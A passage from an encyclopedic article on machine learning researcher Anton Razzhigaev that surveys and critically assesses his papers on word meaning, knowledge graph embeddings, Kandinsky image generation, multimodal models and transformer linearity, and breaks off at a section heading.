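# Anton Razzhigaev: career and research, from Skoltech and Kandinsky to language model internals and self-modifying agents

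## Education and doctorate at Skoltech, 2020–2024

Anton Razzhigaev (Антон Разжигаев) is a Russian machine learning researcher who works on language models, image generation and AI agents. Razzhigaev received a PhD from the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Moscow in October 2024 and has worked at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), also in Russia. Razzhigaev's notable first-author papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, include the 2023 paper on Kandinsky, a model that makes images from text descriptions, and *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), about the inner workings of language models. Since February 2026, Razzhigaev has been best known for an agent that rewrites its own code, which Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues describe in *Ouroboros* (2026).

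### Terms and institutions

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. The text is first split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" ends up different in a text about rivers than in a text about loans. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a change to the vector. Encoder transformers read a whole text at once, and researchers use them mostly to compare or classify texts. Decoders, such as GPT models, predict the next token from those before it.

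Embeddings also exist for whole sentences, images and database entries. Training gives related items embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that accompanies Wikipedia, holds a very large number of these triples. A graph embedding assigns a vector to every entity and relation so that a program can compare facts by arithmetic.

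AIRI is younger than Skoltech and less well known abroad. OpenSanctions, an open database for background checks on companies and people, lists it as an autonomous non-profit organisation, a Russian legal form, and also under state-owned enterprises. AIRI says its mission is to create "universal artificial intelligence systems that solve real-world problems". Its FusionBrain group works on models that combine text with images and other kinds of data. Sources differ on who led the group. AIRI's report on 2022, *результаты 2022 года*, names Tatiana Shavrina as head of natural language processing and FusionBrain, while an undated Math-Net.Ru profile, *Petiushko, Aleksandr Alexandrovich*, names Petiushko as FusionBrain's leader. AIRI shares some people with Sber AI, a research arm of Sber, Russia's largest bank. Semen Budennyy, for example, is head of research and development at Sber AI and a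 scientific consultant at AIRI, according to the Springer Nature profile *About Semen Budennyy*.

### Word meaning across languages

Most of these papers have several authors, and the best guide to who did what is Razzhigaev's doctoral thesis, *Crossroads of Text, Vision, and Graph Models* (2024). In it, he lists six papers as main author and briefly describes his contribution to each. He wrote these descriptions himself, though both supervisors' names appear under the thesis's declaration of authorship.

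The earliest of the six comes from SemEval, a yearly competition in which teams build systems for the same language problem on the same data. *SkoltechNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 2* (Razzhigaev, Arefyev and Panchenko, 2021) addresses the word-in-context task, which is to decide whether a word shared by two sentences has the same meaning in both. In the harder, cross-lingual version, one sentence is in English and the other in French, Russian, Arabic or Chinese. The organisers supplied 8,000 English pairs for training but almost no cross-lingual ones, so the team decided to create some.

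When one sentence of an English pair is machine-translated, the position of the target word is lost. To recover it, the team translated each word of the new sentence back into English separately, using a dictionary and no context. If the original target word appeared among the back-translations, its position marked the target in the new sentence. If it did not, the team discarded the sentence. This filter also removed words without a one-word equivalent, such as the Russian *кипяток*, which means "boiling water".

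The team's classifier took the embeddings of the target word in both sentences from XLM-R, an encoder that covers about 100 languages. It merged the two vectors and passed the result to a small network that outputs the probability of a shared meaning. The common way to merge vectors, placing them end to end, makes the result depend on which sentence comes first, although the order doesn't affect whether the meaning is shared. After training on English alone, the classifier reached 67.0% accuracy on French pairs with this method and 82.1% with a merge that ignores the order (the products of matching numbers plus their absolute differences).

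The synthetic data helped in all four language pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | English–French | English–Russian | English–Arabic | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pairs only | 64.1% | 61.4% | 59.1% | 52.9% |
| All synthetic pairs for that language | 72.6% | 71.4% | 62.7% | 60.1% |
| All real and synthetic data together | 73.5% | 72.8% | 58.8% | 52.1% |

The gain disappeared in Arabic and Chinese when the team pooled all the data. Razzhigaev and colleagues attributed the lower scores in these two languages to word structure and script, but that alone would not explain why adding data lowered the scores. The thesis credits Razzhigaev with the idea, the algorithm and all the experiments.

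### MEKER: graph embeddings in less memory

Razzhigaev next moved from text to knowledge graphs. With *MEKER*, Chekalina, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2022) aimed to compute embeddings for a large graph on a single graphics card, where the usual methods ran out of memory.

They treat the graph as a three-dimensional table with a cell for every possible combination of subject, relation and object. The cell holds 1 if the graph contains that fact and 0 if not. For millions of entities the full table would be far too large to store, so MEKER approximates it with two small ones: $A$, with a row of $R$ numbers for each entity, and $B$, with a row for each relation. The estimate for subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$ is

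$$m = \sum_{k=1}^{R} A_{s,k}\, B_{r,k}\, A_{o,k}$$

Training adjusts the rows to minimise the loss $\log(1+e^{m}) - xm$, where $x$ is the true value, 1 or 0. The slope of this loss is $e^{m}/(1+e^{m}) - x$, the predicted probability of the fact minus the true value. MEKER saves memory by computing slopes directly from this formula, without the second copy of all the parameters that standard training software keeps for backpropagation.

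On a standard test graph of 14,541 entities, MEKER used 79 MB of graphics memory. The method with the next lowest memory use needed 138 MB, and QuatE, the most accurate, needed 2,367 MB. MEKER was almost as accurate as QuatE, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.359 compared with 0.361. In this test, each method receives true facts with one entity missing and ranks all entities as candidates for the gap. The score is 1 if the right entity always comes first.

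The advantage was less clear on the large graphs the team had designed the method for. On a Wikidata extract of about 4 million entities and 13 million facts, MEKER took 21.0 GB, half as much as PyTorch-BigGraph, an established system for large graphs. But ComplEx, an older method, needed only 20.2 GB when the team ran it with sparse embeddings, a memory-saving option in existing software. MEKER still ranked better, at 0.269 against 0.247. The formula is also limited because subjects and objects share table $A$. Swapping them leaves $m$ unchanged, so "France, capital, Paris" and "Paris, capital, France" get the same score. Chekalina and colleagues note this kind of limit in an earlier method, DistMult.

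To try the embeddings on a practical task, the team built a small question answering program, Text2Graph. It answered 49.06% of the simple questions in a Russian benchmark with MEKER embeddings and 48.84% with PyTorch-BigGraph embeddings, so the choice of embeddings made little difference. The existing systems in the comparison scored between 30% and 33%. Later work kept Text2Graph's design.

Razzhigaev was the second of five authors on MEKER. His thesis does not include the paper in its list of publications, so it does not describe his contribution. The SemEval paper of August 2021 gives Skoltech as his only affiliation, while MEKER, from April 2022, gives both Skoltech and AIRI, which helps to date his AIRI post. A short undated biography on the conference-talk site Underline, *Anton Razzhigaev*, describes him as a PhD student at Skoltech and research associate at AIRI who also writes AbstractDL,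 a Telegram channel that reviews new papers. It gives no start date for either position and mentions no earlier degree.

### M3M: answering simple questions in many languages

In *A System for Answering Simple Questions in Multiple Languages*, Razzhigaev, Salnikov and colleagues (2023) turned the Text2Graph design into M3M ("multilingual triple match"), a public system with an online demonstration. M3M handles questions whose answer is one link away from an entity in the question. It extends KEQA, an earlier English-only method by Huang and colleagues.

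For "What is the capital of France?" the system goes through these steps:

1. It picks out the name "France" and looks it up in an index of Wikidata entities. Every fact that starts from a matching entity becomes a candidate: France, capital, Paris; France, currency, euro; France, continent, Europe; and so on.
2. An encoder, multilingual BERT, turns the whole question into one vector. Khamadeev (2023), in *A new System for Answering Simple Questions surpassed ChatGPT in accuracy*, an article for AIRI, gives its length as 768 numbers.
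3. Three small networks convert this vector into three others: a guess at the graph embedding of the subject, one for the relation and one for the object. The networks learned the conversion from questions with known answers.
4. For each candidate fact, the system takes the cosine similarity between each guess and the matching part of the fact, and adds up the three. With $y$ for the guesses and $e$ for the graph embeddings, the score is $\cos(y_s, e_s) + \cos(y_r, e_r) + \cos(y_o, e_o)$.
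5. It ranks the candidates by this sum and returns the object of the top one, which should be Paris.

All facts about the country France share the same subject, so only the relation and the object distinguish them. The subject term matters when several entities have the same name, such as a country and a ship. The graph embeddings do not depend on language, so a question in Russian only needs roughly the same vector as its English counterpart, which the multilingual encoder produces.

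The team compared M3M with other systems of the time on three sets of simple questions. Each percentage is the share of questions for which a system's first answer was right.

| System | SimpleQuestions (English) | RuBQ (Russian) | RuBQ (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3M | 53.5% | 48.4% | 49.5% |
| KEQA, retrained on the same graph embeddings | 48.9% | – | 33.8% |
| QAnswer, a rule-based system | 33.3% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
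| T5, a language model fine-tuned on questions | 20.4% | – | 42.75% |
| GPT-3 | 28.5% | 18.1% | 34.2% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.75% | 27.0% | 30.1% |

ChatGPT's low scores, which made the headline of Khamadeev's article, are the weakest part of the comparison. M3M had direct access to a database containing the answers, while ChatGPT relied on what it had retained from training. A language model's answer also had to match one of the listed names exactly. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that ChatGPT often replied that the answer was unknown or asked for more information, and they thought a better prompt might fix this. The figures date from early 2023 and don't apply to current models. The fairest comparison is with KEQA on the same graph embeddings, where M3M was ahead by about 5 points on one set and 16 on the other. M3M's Russian score was no higher than the one Text2Graph had reached a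 year earlier.

M3M's strength was its consistency across languages. On Mintaka-Simple, a set of questions in eight languages, its accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 26.1%. A fine-tuned version of the language model Flan-T5 reached 35.3% in English, but 0.2% in Arabic and zero in Hindi. It averaged 19.4%, compared with 25.0% for M3M.

M3M cannot answer questions that need two links, such as "What is the population of the capital of France?", and it cannot detect them. The team proposed adding a separate classifier to screen them out. According to the paper, Razzhigaev and Mikhail Salnikov contributed equally. According to the thesis, Razzhigaev developed the algorithm, trained the model and calculated the scores of the rival systems. Only Razzhigaev and Alexander Panchenko co-wrote both this paper and MEKER.

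Between 2020 and 2025, Razzhigaev also co-wrote several security papers on weaknesses in face recognition systems and in models that handle both images and text. The computer science bibliography dblp lists them under *Anton Razzhigaev*.

### The thesis and its jury

Razzhigaev wrote the thesis in Skoltech's programme in Computational and Data Science and Engineering. Panchenko, an associate professor at Skoltech, supervised it, and Andrey Kuznetsov was the co-supervisor. In the acknowledgements, Razzhigaev thanks Panchenko for the introduction to natural language processing and Kuznetsov for the freedom to choose research directions. Panchenko co-authored all three papers above and the Kandinsky paper. Kuznetsov co-authored most of the later papers, up to and including Ouroboros.

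Besides M3M, the thesis has chapters on Kandinsky and on a way to shorten the pixel sequences from which a transformer generates images. Other chapters cover OmniDialog and OmniFusion, a test set and a model for dialogue that goes beyond text, and the geometry and linearity of embeddings inside language models. Razzhigaev presents embedding techniques as the common theme of the thesis.

Jury members disagreed about how well that theme connects the parts of the thesis. In Skoltech's *Jury Member Report* (2024), one juror called the thesis "a collection of 5-6 independent results" and wrote that little effort had gone into a story to unite them. The juror asked for a better introduction and more links between chapters, and suspected that the bibliography contained repeated entries because the text had been compiled from finished papers. The same juror praised the quality of the research and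 the conferences where it appeared, and considered the results highly relevant in practice because most were working applications.

In a second *Jury Member Report*, Sergey Zagoruyko (2024), an assistant professor at Skoltech, identified the transformer as a unifying element of the thesis. He argued that research across so many fields would have been hard to imagine before that architecture existed, and called the thesis an important step towards unifying them. He criticized it for lacking "visionary thoughts" on the impact and future implications of the work, and said that some methods, such as the one for pixel sequences, needed trials at larger scale and on other data.

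The word "collection" fits the thesis, since nearly every chapter has its own introduction, survey of related work and conclusion. Most of machine learning used transformers by 2024, so their use does little to connect these particular chapters. Three of the chapters share something more specific, a method for connecting different types of data. M3M learns a map from text embeddings to graph embeddings, Kandinsky has a component that learns one from text embeddings to image embeddings, and OmniFusion uses adapters to bring images into a language model. The chapters on geometry and linearity instead examine what happens to embeddings inside a model.

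Razzhigaev defended his thesis at Skoltech on 4 October 2024 before a jury of eight headed by Evgeny Burnaev. Two jurors' names also appear alongside Razzhigaev's on earlier papers, Nikolay Arefyev's on the SemEval paper and Aleksandr Petiushko's on the face recognition work. The jury accepted the thesis "as is", according to Skoltech's *Anton Razzhigaev PhD Thesis Defense* (2024), and Skoltech awarded the degree.

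## Kandinsky and multimodal models with Sber AI and AIRI, 2022–2024

From 2022, Razzhigaev also published on image generation, with co-authors including Andrey Kuznetsov and Denis Dimitrov. Kuznetsov and Dimitrov listed AIRI as their affiliation in 2022, and both Sber AI and AIRI in 2023.

### Pixel-Level BPE

In 2020 OpenAI applied the token-by-token method of its GPT models to pictures with Image GPT (iGPT), which predicts an image pixel by pixel. With one token for each red, green and blue value, a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels comes to 49,152 tokens. A transformer compares every token with every other one, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons. OpenAI therefore kept its images very small.

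In *Pixel-Level BPE for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Razzhigaev, Voronov and colleagues (2022) shortened the sequences with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a text compression method that GPT models also use to form their tokens. BPE replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a single new symbol and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

To use BPE on images, the team first turned each image into text. They divided each of a pixel's three colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by 26 and dropped the remainder to get three digits from 0 to 9. Together the digits make a number from 0 to 999, and each number stands for one character. A pixel with the values 150, 112 and 255 becomes 5, 4 and 9, or character number 549. This reduces the palette to 1,000 colours, still more than the 512 that iGPT had used.

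A larger vocabulary gives shorter sequences but a bigger model. The team chose 30,000 tokens, which made sequences about nine times shorter for grey images and four times shorter for colour. At those ratios, a 112 by 112 pixel image takes about 1,400 tokens in grey and 3,100 in colour. The paper's estimate of about 1,000 tokens is close only to the grey figure.

The model had 484 million parameters and generated faces at 112 by 112 pixels. OpenAI's published examples came from a much larger model and measured 32 by 32. Razzhigaev and colleagues concluded that the compression does not reduce quality, but they judged the pictures only by eye, which is weak evidence. They had better evidence that the model learned useful features. When they trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer, even the first layer helped to recognise objects. With raw pixels, the first few layers did no better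 than chance. The team attributes this difference to the fact that a BPE token already stands for a common run of pixels and so carries some meaning.

*Multidimensional Byte Pair Encoding* (2024) notes that the method works only on images flattened into a one-dimensional sequence. It can merge horizontally adjacent pixels but not vertically adjacent ones. In the thesis, Razzhigaev says that the idea, the algorithm and all the experiments were his.

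### How Kandinsky makes an image

By late 2022, image generation was moving from token-by-token methods to diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image is left. Sber's Kandinsky 1.0, from June 2022, generated images token by token, and Kandinsky 2.0, from November, was the first of the family to use diffusion, according to the history in Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025).

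The next version, Kandinsky 2.1, came out in April 2023 and has 3.3 billion parameters. Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov and colleagues presented its design in *Kandinsky* (2023) at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. The design depends on CLIP, a text encoder and an image encoder that OpenAI trained together so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings.

For the prompt "a corgi gliding on the wave", the model goes through these steps:

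1. Two encoders turn the prompt into embeddings. One is CLIP's text encoder and the other is a multilingual encoder based on XLM-R, which Razzhigaev had used in the SemEval work.
2. The image prior, a transformer with 20 layers and about a billion parameters, takes the CLIP text embedding and predicts an image embedding. The result should resemble the vector that CLIP would give to an actual picture of a surfing corgi.
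3. A diffusion network of 1.22 billion parameters starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the predicted image embedding and the text embeddings. It works on a compressed form of the image, called the latent, because this takes much less computation than working on pixels.
4. The MoVQ decoder expands the finished latent into the full picture.

Razzhigaev and colleagues describe Kandinsky as the first model to combine an image prior with latent diffusion. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had an image prior but ran diffusion on pixels, while Stable Diffusion ran diffusion on latents without a prior. The team had begun with multilingual text encoders alone and found that CLIP image embeddings gave better pictures.

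They also found that the decoder limited picture quality more than anything else, so they trained their own version of MoVQ. They tested it by compressing images and rebuilding them. The better of two versions with 67 million parameters, the size Kandinsky uses, rebuilt images slightly more faithfully than an autoencoder from CompVis, the group behind Stable Diffusion. A version four times larger did clearly better.

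The team released the code and the trained model under a licence that allows commercial use. The public could try Kandinsky through a Telegram bot and a website, which could also fill in erased parts of a picture or extend it beyond its edges.

### The claim to be the best open model

Razzhigaev and colleagues called Kandinsky the top open-source model in measurable image quality, based on its FID (Fréchet inception distance). FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. On COCO-30K, a standard set of captioned photographs, Kandinsky scored 8.03 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 8.59. Among closed models, Google's Imagen (7.27) and eDiff-I (6.95) scored better than Kandinsky, while DALL-E 2 (10.39) scored worse.

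The ranking depends on which FID score is used for IF, a model from the DeepFloyd group that the team considered Kandinsky's closest open competitor. IF's makers had reported 7.19, which would have put it ahead of Kandinsky. Razzhigaev and colleagues got 15.10 when they ran IF themselves, and they ranked it by that number. They disclosed the makers' figure beside their results table but did not explain the gap. One possible cause is the guidance scale, which controls how closely a model follows the prompt and affects FID. The team looked for the best value for Kandinsky but does not mention doing so for IF. Without an explanation for the gap, Kandinsky's first place among open models is doubtful.

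The score of 8.03 also belongs to a version of Kandinsky that people liked less. The team had tried several image priors, including one that replaces the billion-parameter transformer with a single matrix $W$ and an offset $b$:

$$e_{\text{image}} = W e_{\text{text}} + b$$

This linear prior had the best FID. The CLIP score in the table measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better.

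| Image prior | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (the transformer described above) | 9.86 | 0.287 |
| Linear | 8.03 | 0.261 |
| Residual (a deeper network without attention) | 8.61 | 0.249 |
| None (text embeddings used directly) | 25.92 | 0.256 |

Human raters preferred the diffusion prior. The team used it in a blind comparison of Kandinsky with competing models, in which raters cast 5,000 votes on images for prompts from DrawBench, a Google test set. With this prior, however, Kandinsky's FID was 9.86, worse than Stable Diffusion 2.1's. The claim in the paper's abstract cites only the FID of the linear version.

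In his report for Skoltech, Burnaev, who headed the thesis jury, asked for more discussion of why FID and human evaluation disagreed about the priors. He also called Kandinsky's results "competitive" among open-source models, which is more modest than the paper's wording. Part of the reason for the disagreement is probably that FID compares whole sets of images without checking whether each picture fits its prompt. The CLIP score does check this, and the diffusion prior scored highest on it. The prompts also differed, since COCO captions describe ordinary photographs and DrawBench prompts are deliberately difficult. In *Kandinsky 5.0*, the model's later developers write that automatic metrics often correlate weakly with human judgement, and they compare their models with rivals mainly through side-by-side human votes.

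If the linear prior, a single matrix, can do most of what a large transformer does, CLIP's text and image embeddings may be related almost linearly. To test this, the team trained a linear prior on only 500 captioned pictures of cats. They were astonished at how well it handled other subjects, and they show its picture for "astronaut riding a horse" as an example. They give no score for this "cat prior", so the experiment is suggestive at most. Razzhigaev later looked for linear relations inside language models.

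### Who built it, and later versions

Of the paper's ten authors, Arseniy Shakhmatov, Anastasia Maltseva, Vladimir Arkhipkin, Igor Pavlov, Ilya Ryabov and Angelina Kuts worked at Sber AI. Kuznetsov and Dimitrov were affiliated with both Sber AI and AIRI, and Razzhigaev and Panchenko with both AIRI and Skoltech. In the thesis, Razzhigaev writes that he was responsible for the architecture design and multilingualism, ran the experiments with image priors and led the human evaluation. He does not list the MoVQ decoder, the training data or the public website among his contributions.

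Razzhigaev did not co-author *Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report* (Arkhipkin, Filatov and colleagues, 2023), which covers the next major version, and is not a listed contributor to Kandinsky 5.0, which Dimitrov supervised. The Kandinsky family now includes models that generate video with synchronised sound (Kandinsky Lab, *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, 2026). Sber presented Kandinsky 6.5 on 26 November 2026, according to *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (Ведомости, 2026). In early December it released a world model, Kandinsky WM 1.5, and a driving simulator built on it, according to *Сбербанк выпустил открытую модель мира Kandinsky WM 1.5* (CNews, 2026).

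### OmniDialog and OmniFusion

Kandinsky turns text into images. In 2024 Razzhigaev and many of the same colleagues published work on language models that take images and sound as input. Elizaveta Goncharova joined them on both papers below. The OmniFusion report lists its authors' affiliations collectively as AIRI, Sber AI and Skoltech and does not list them individually.

*OmniDialog* (Razzhigaev, Kurkin and colleagues, 2024) is a test set for multimodal models, with more than 4,000 dialogues that combine text, images and audio and draw on facts from Wikidata. The dialogues average ten turns, and human experts annotated and cross-checked all of them. Some include misleading or irrelevant pictures and sounds to prevent models from doing well by taking shortcuts. The team also tested text-only models to learn how much the images and audio matter. Razzhigaev is the first author, but the publication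 list in the thesis omits the paper and so does not describe his part in it.

*OmniFusion Technical Report* (Goncharova, Razzhigaev and colleagues, 2024) describes OmniFusion, a model that answers questions about pictures. It combines an existing language model with 7 billion parameters and an existing image encoder. In the basic version, the encoder, from CLIP, divides a picture into 576 patches and produces a vector for each. A small network called an adapter converts these vectors into the form of the language model's token embeddings, so the language model can process the picture as it would text. Two special tokens mark where the picture begins and ends.

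The team first trained only the adapter and the special tokens, on 1.2 million captioned images. They then fine-tuned the model on dialogues and questions about images. This takes far less computing power than training a model on text and images from the start, and eight graphics cards were enough for all the experiments.

As with Kandinsky's prior, a simple connection worked well. An adapter with two plain layers matched or outperformed one built from a transformer layer, which scored up to 4 points lower on tasks that involve reading text in images. Goncharova and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's training has already aligned its image embeddings with text. They also suspect that a larger adapter would need more training data.

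Other changes made more difference. Adding a second image encoder, DINOv2, and summing the two encoders' features raised accuracy on questions about text in images from 57.2% to 60.9%. For documents, the team split each image into tiles and encoded them separately to keep small print legible. With tiling, OmniFusion scored 46.8% on DocVQA, a test with scanned documents, and 62.8% after the team added 20,000 training examples from Russian documents.

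According to the report's abstract, OmniFusion's best setup scored highest among comparable open models, but the detailed results are more mixed. LLaVA-NeXT was the main open rival, and GPT-4V was a closed OpenAI model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | VQAv2 (questions about photos) | POPE (detecting invented objects) | MMMU (university-level problems) | MM-Vet (open-ended answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
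| OmniFusion, high resolution | 80.9 | 87.2 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80.1 | 86.4 | 35.1 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 80.9 | 86.3 | 35.9 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4V | – | – | 56.8 | 49.9 |

OmniFusion never beat the LLaVA-NeXT model of the same size by more than 1.5 points, and it trailed that model by almost 5 on MM-Vet. It was 20 points behind GPT-4V on MMMU. These results come from a version built on GigaChat-7B, Sber's proprietary language model. The team's open release uses Mistral-7B instead and scored 33.1% on MM-Vet at standard resolution. Goncharova and colleagues planned to connect OmniFusion to Kandinsky so it could also produce and edit images during a conversation.

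Razzhigaev's contribution to OmniFusion is unclear. In his thesis abstract, he writes "I developed OmniFusion", but the thesis's publication list puts the report under co-authored work, with Goncharova first and Razzhigaev second of nine authors. Neither the list nor the OmniFusion report describes what he did. Goncharova and Kuznetsov also worked with him on his next subject, the internals of language models.

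## The turn to the internals of language models, 2023–2025

While Kandinsky was in development, Razzhigaev used the freedom Kuznetsov gave him to study how embeddings behave inside existing models. His first paper on the subject, a Skoltech paper co-authored with Panchenko, was about CLIP, the model whose image embeddings Kandinsky's prior learns to predict.

In *On Isotropy of Multimodal Embeddings* (2023), Tyshchuk, Karpikova and colleagues measured how evenly CLIP's embeddings spread through the available space (isotropy) rather than pointing in a few directions (anisotropy). CLIP's image embeddings all lie in a cone, so any two of them have a positive cosine similarity. Most of this effect comes from a shared offset, and the embeddings spread out fairly evenly once the team subtracted their average. The cone was there before training, even with the network's bias terms set to zero.

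The team then looked for the single matrix that best maps caption embeddings to the embeddings of the matching pictures. Kandinsky's linear prior is the same kind of map, and Razzhigaev later applied the idea to the layers of language models. He was fifth of six authors on the CLIP paper, which his thesis lists as co-authored work without describing his part. His *Thesis Changes Log* shows that he specified his contributions to the main-author papers in response to the external review.

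### Anisotropy and dimension

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measured two properties of embeddings, layer by layer, on text from the English Wikipedia. Co-author Ivan Oseledets, a researcher at both AIRI and Skoltech, also co-wrote three of the later papers below. None of the four papers specifies what he contributed.

The first property is anisotropy. The team put thousands of embeddings from one layer into a matrix, subtracted their average and computed the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The score is

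$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

This is the share of total variation that lies along the direction with the most variation. The team subtracted the average first, so a shared offset like CLIP's cannot produce a high score.

The second property is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe the embeddings locally. A sheet of paper has two, even when it is crumpled in three-dimensional space. The estimate uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each embedding to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the share of points for which $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The team estimated $d$ from how fast this share drops as $\mu$ grows.

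Anisotropy stayed roughly level across the layers of encoders such as BERT, but in decoders, including the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models, it followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers. In training checkpoints of two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, anisotropy grew and then levelled off.

The average intrinsic dimension across all layers, by contrast, rose sharply early in training and later declined. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model first spreads information over many dimensions and then compresses it into more compact concepts. This explanation is more speculative than the rise and fall itself, which seems solid because it appeared in several models and two other estimation methods gave similar results. The team acknowledges, however, that the pattern might depend on the training data or settings. Performance improved steadily through both phases, so intrinsic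 dimension alone doesn't indicate how good a model is.

In his jury report for Skoltech, Aleksandr Petiushko asked how strongly the two measures correlate and how dimension varies with depth in decoders, which averaging over layers hides. Razzhigaev's stated contribution was the idea and the experimental analysis of both properties. Researchers still study the geometry of embeddings during training, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites the paper.

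### "Your Transformer is Secretly Linear"

The best-known result of this period concerns how embeddings change from one transformer layer to the next. The layers contain nonlinear operations, without which a stack of them could do no more than a single matrix. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of each step between layers a linear map can reproduce. A linear map multiplies every embedding by the same matrix. The paper appeared at ACL 2024, a leading language technology conference.

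Let $X$ hold the embeddings of many tokens at one layer and $Y$ those of the same tokens at the next. The team centres both, then scales each to an overall size of 1, which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The score is

$$\text{linearity} = 1 - \min_{A} \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2$$

where $A$ can be any matrix and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that one matrix predicts the next layer perfectly. The formula adapts Procrustes similarity, an older measure that allows only rotations and reflections.

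All the decoders that the team tested, including models from the GPT, Llama, OPT and Bloom families, scored close to 1 (0.99 in the abstract). The residual connection alone can produce such a score, because it keeps each layer's input in its output, so a high score doesn't show that the nonlinear parts hardly matter.

Suppose that $X$ has size 1 and that the layer adds a change of size 0.1 at right angles to it. The squared size of the result is $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. One choice of $A$ copies the input and scales it down slightly. It misses the whole change, but the squared error after scaling is only $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.0099. The best matrix does at least as well, so the score is at least 0.99, however nonlinear the change is. If the change is half the size of the input, the same argument shows only that the score is at least 0.8.

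Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer's own contribution is "remarkably low" compared with the embedding it is added to, which they say partly explains the high scores. When they subtracted each layer's input and scored only the change, linearity dropped considerably. Fine-tuning the model OPT-1.3B on a set of yes-or-no questions raised this score without the residual by 0.382. Since no score can exceed 1, it must have been 0.62 or lower before fine-tuning.

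The headline therefore has little support in its literal sense, because the 0.99 mainly reflects the similarity of embeddings in neighbouring layers. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) describes linear regressions fitted to the feed-forward parts of transformer layers, and concludes that models do not simply bypass the nonlinear function there. The abstract of the 2024 paper also calls the linearity "exclusive to transformer decoders", but the paper's limitations section says that the analysis focuses on decoders and may not extend to encoders. Encoders also have residual connections, so there is no obvious reason for them to score much lower.

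The work on pruning is more informative because it tests what a layer contributes to the model's output. The team removed the most linear layers one by one and measured how well the shortened model predicted text. Removing a few made the predictions only a little worse, and the loss was even smaller when the team replaced the layers with fitted matrices and then trained those matrices to imitate the original layers. Some layers therefore contribute something that a matrix can largely replace. The team describes the resulting reduction in model size as slight.

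Razzhigaev and colleagues also report that linearity falls while a model learns general language and rises again during fine-tuning for a specific task. The two findings may not be comparable, because the paper describes the first as a trend in embeddings that include the residual, while the fine-tuning figures exclude it.

### Training with a cosine penalty

The team then tried to influence linearity during training. They trained small models of the Mistral design from scratch on simple stories and textbooks, and added a penalty for differences in direction between neighbouring layers:

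$$L = \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_{i-1})\bigr)$$

Here $e_i$ is a token's embedding after layer $i$, and $\lambda = 0.5$ sets the strength of the penalty. They evaluated the models on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, and had GPT-4 rate the models' stories.

| Model | SuperGLUE average | GPT-4's average story rating |
|---|---|---|
| 650 million parameters | 43.33 | 5.39 |
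| The same with the cosine penalty | 46.06 | 6.08 |
| 150 million parameters | 41.10 | 4.86 |
| The same with the cosine penalty | 42.78 | 5.44 |

The team also tried penalizing the squared distance between layers on the smaller model, but this helped less. The gains from the cosine version are encouraging but uneven. A third of the larger model's SuperGLUE gain comes from one task, BoolQ, where accuracy rose from 48.5% to 57.5%. Several other scores are close to chance. On WiC, a version of the word-in-context task from Razzhigaev's SemEval paper, the larger model scored 51.1% without the penalty and 50.0% with it. The results tables also don't show how much scores varied across repeated training runs.

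The penalty pulls neighbouring layers together, which should make the steps between them look more linear, but the layers became less linear when measured without their residual. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesize that the model has less room to change its embeddings and compensates by making the changes more nonlinear. Petiushko asked for a deeper analysis of this hypothesis.

Petiushko also suggested measuring linearity between any two layers, not only neighbours. This would be a much better test of whether the whole model is linear, because small changes add up. If each of 30 consecutive layers adds a change like the one in the illustration, always at right angles to everything before it, the guaranteed score between the first and last embeddings is $1/1.01^{30}$, or about 0.74. In a separate jury report for Skoltech, Evgeny Burnaev asked about real-world applications of the linear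 relation. The paper develops one such application, pruning.

According to the thesis, Razzhigaev proposed the original idea, wrote the first working version of the linearity analysis and ran the experiments with the penalty. He doesn't list the pruning experiments among his contributions.

### LLM-Microscope and the role of punctuation

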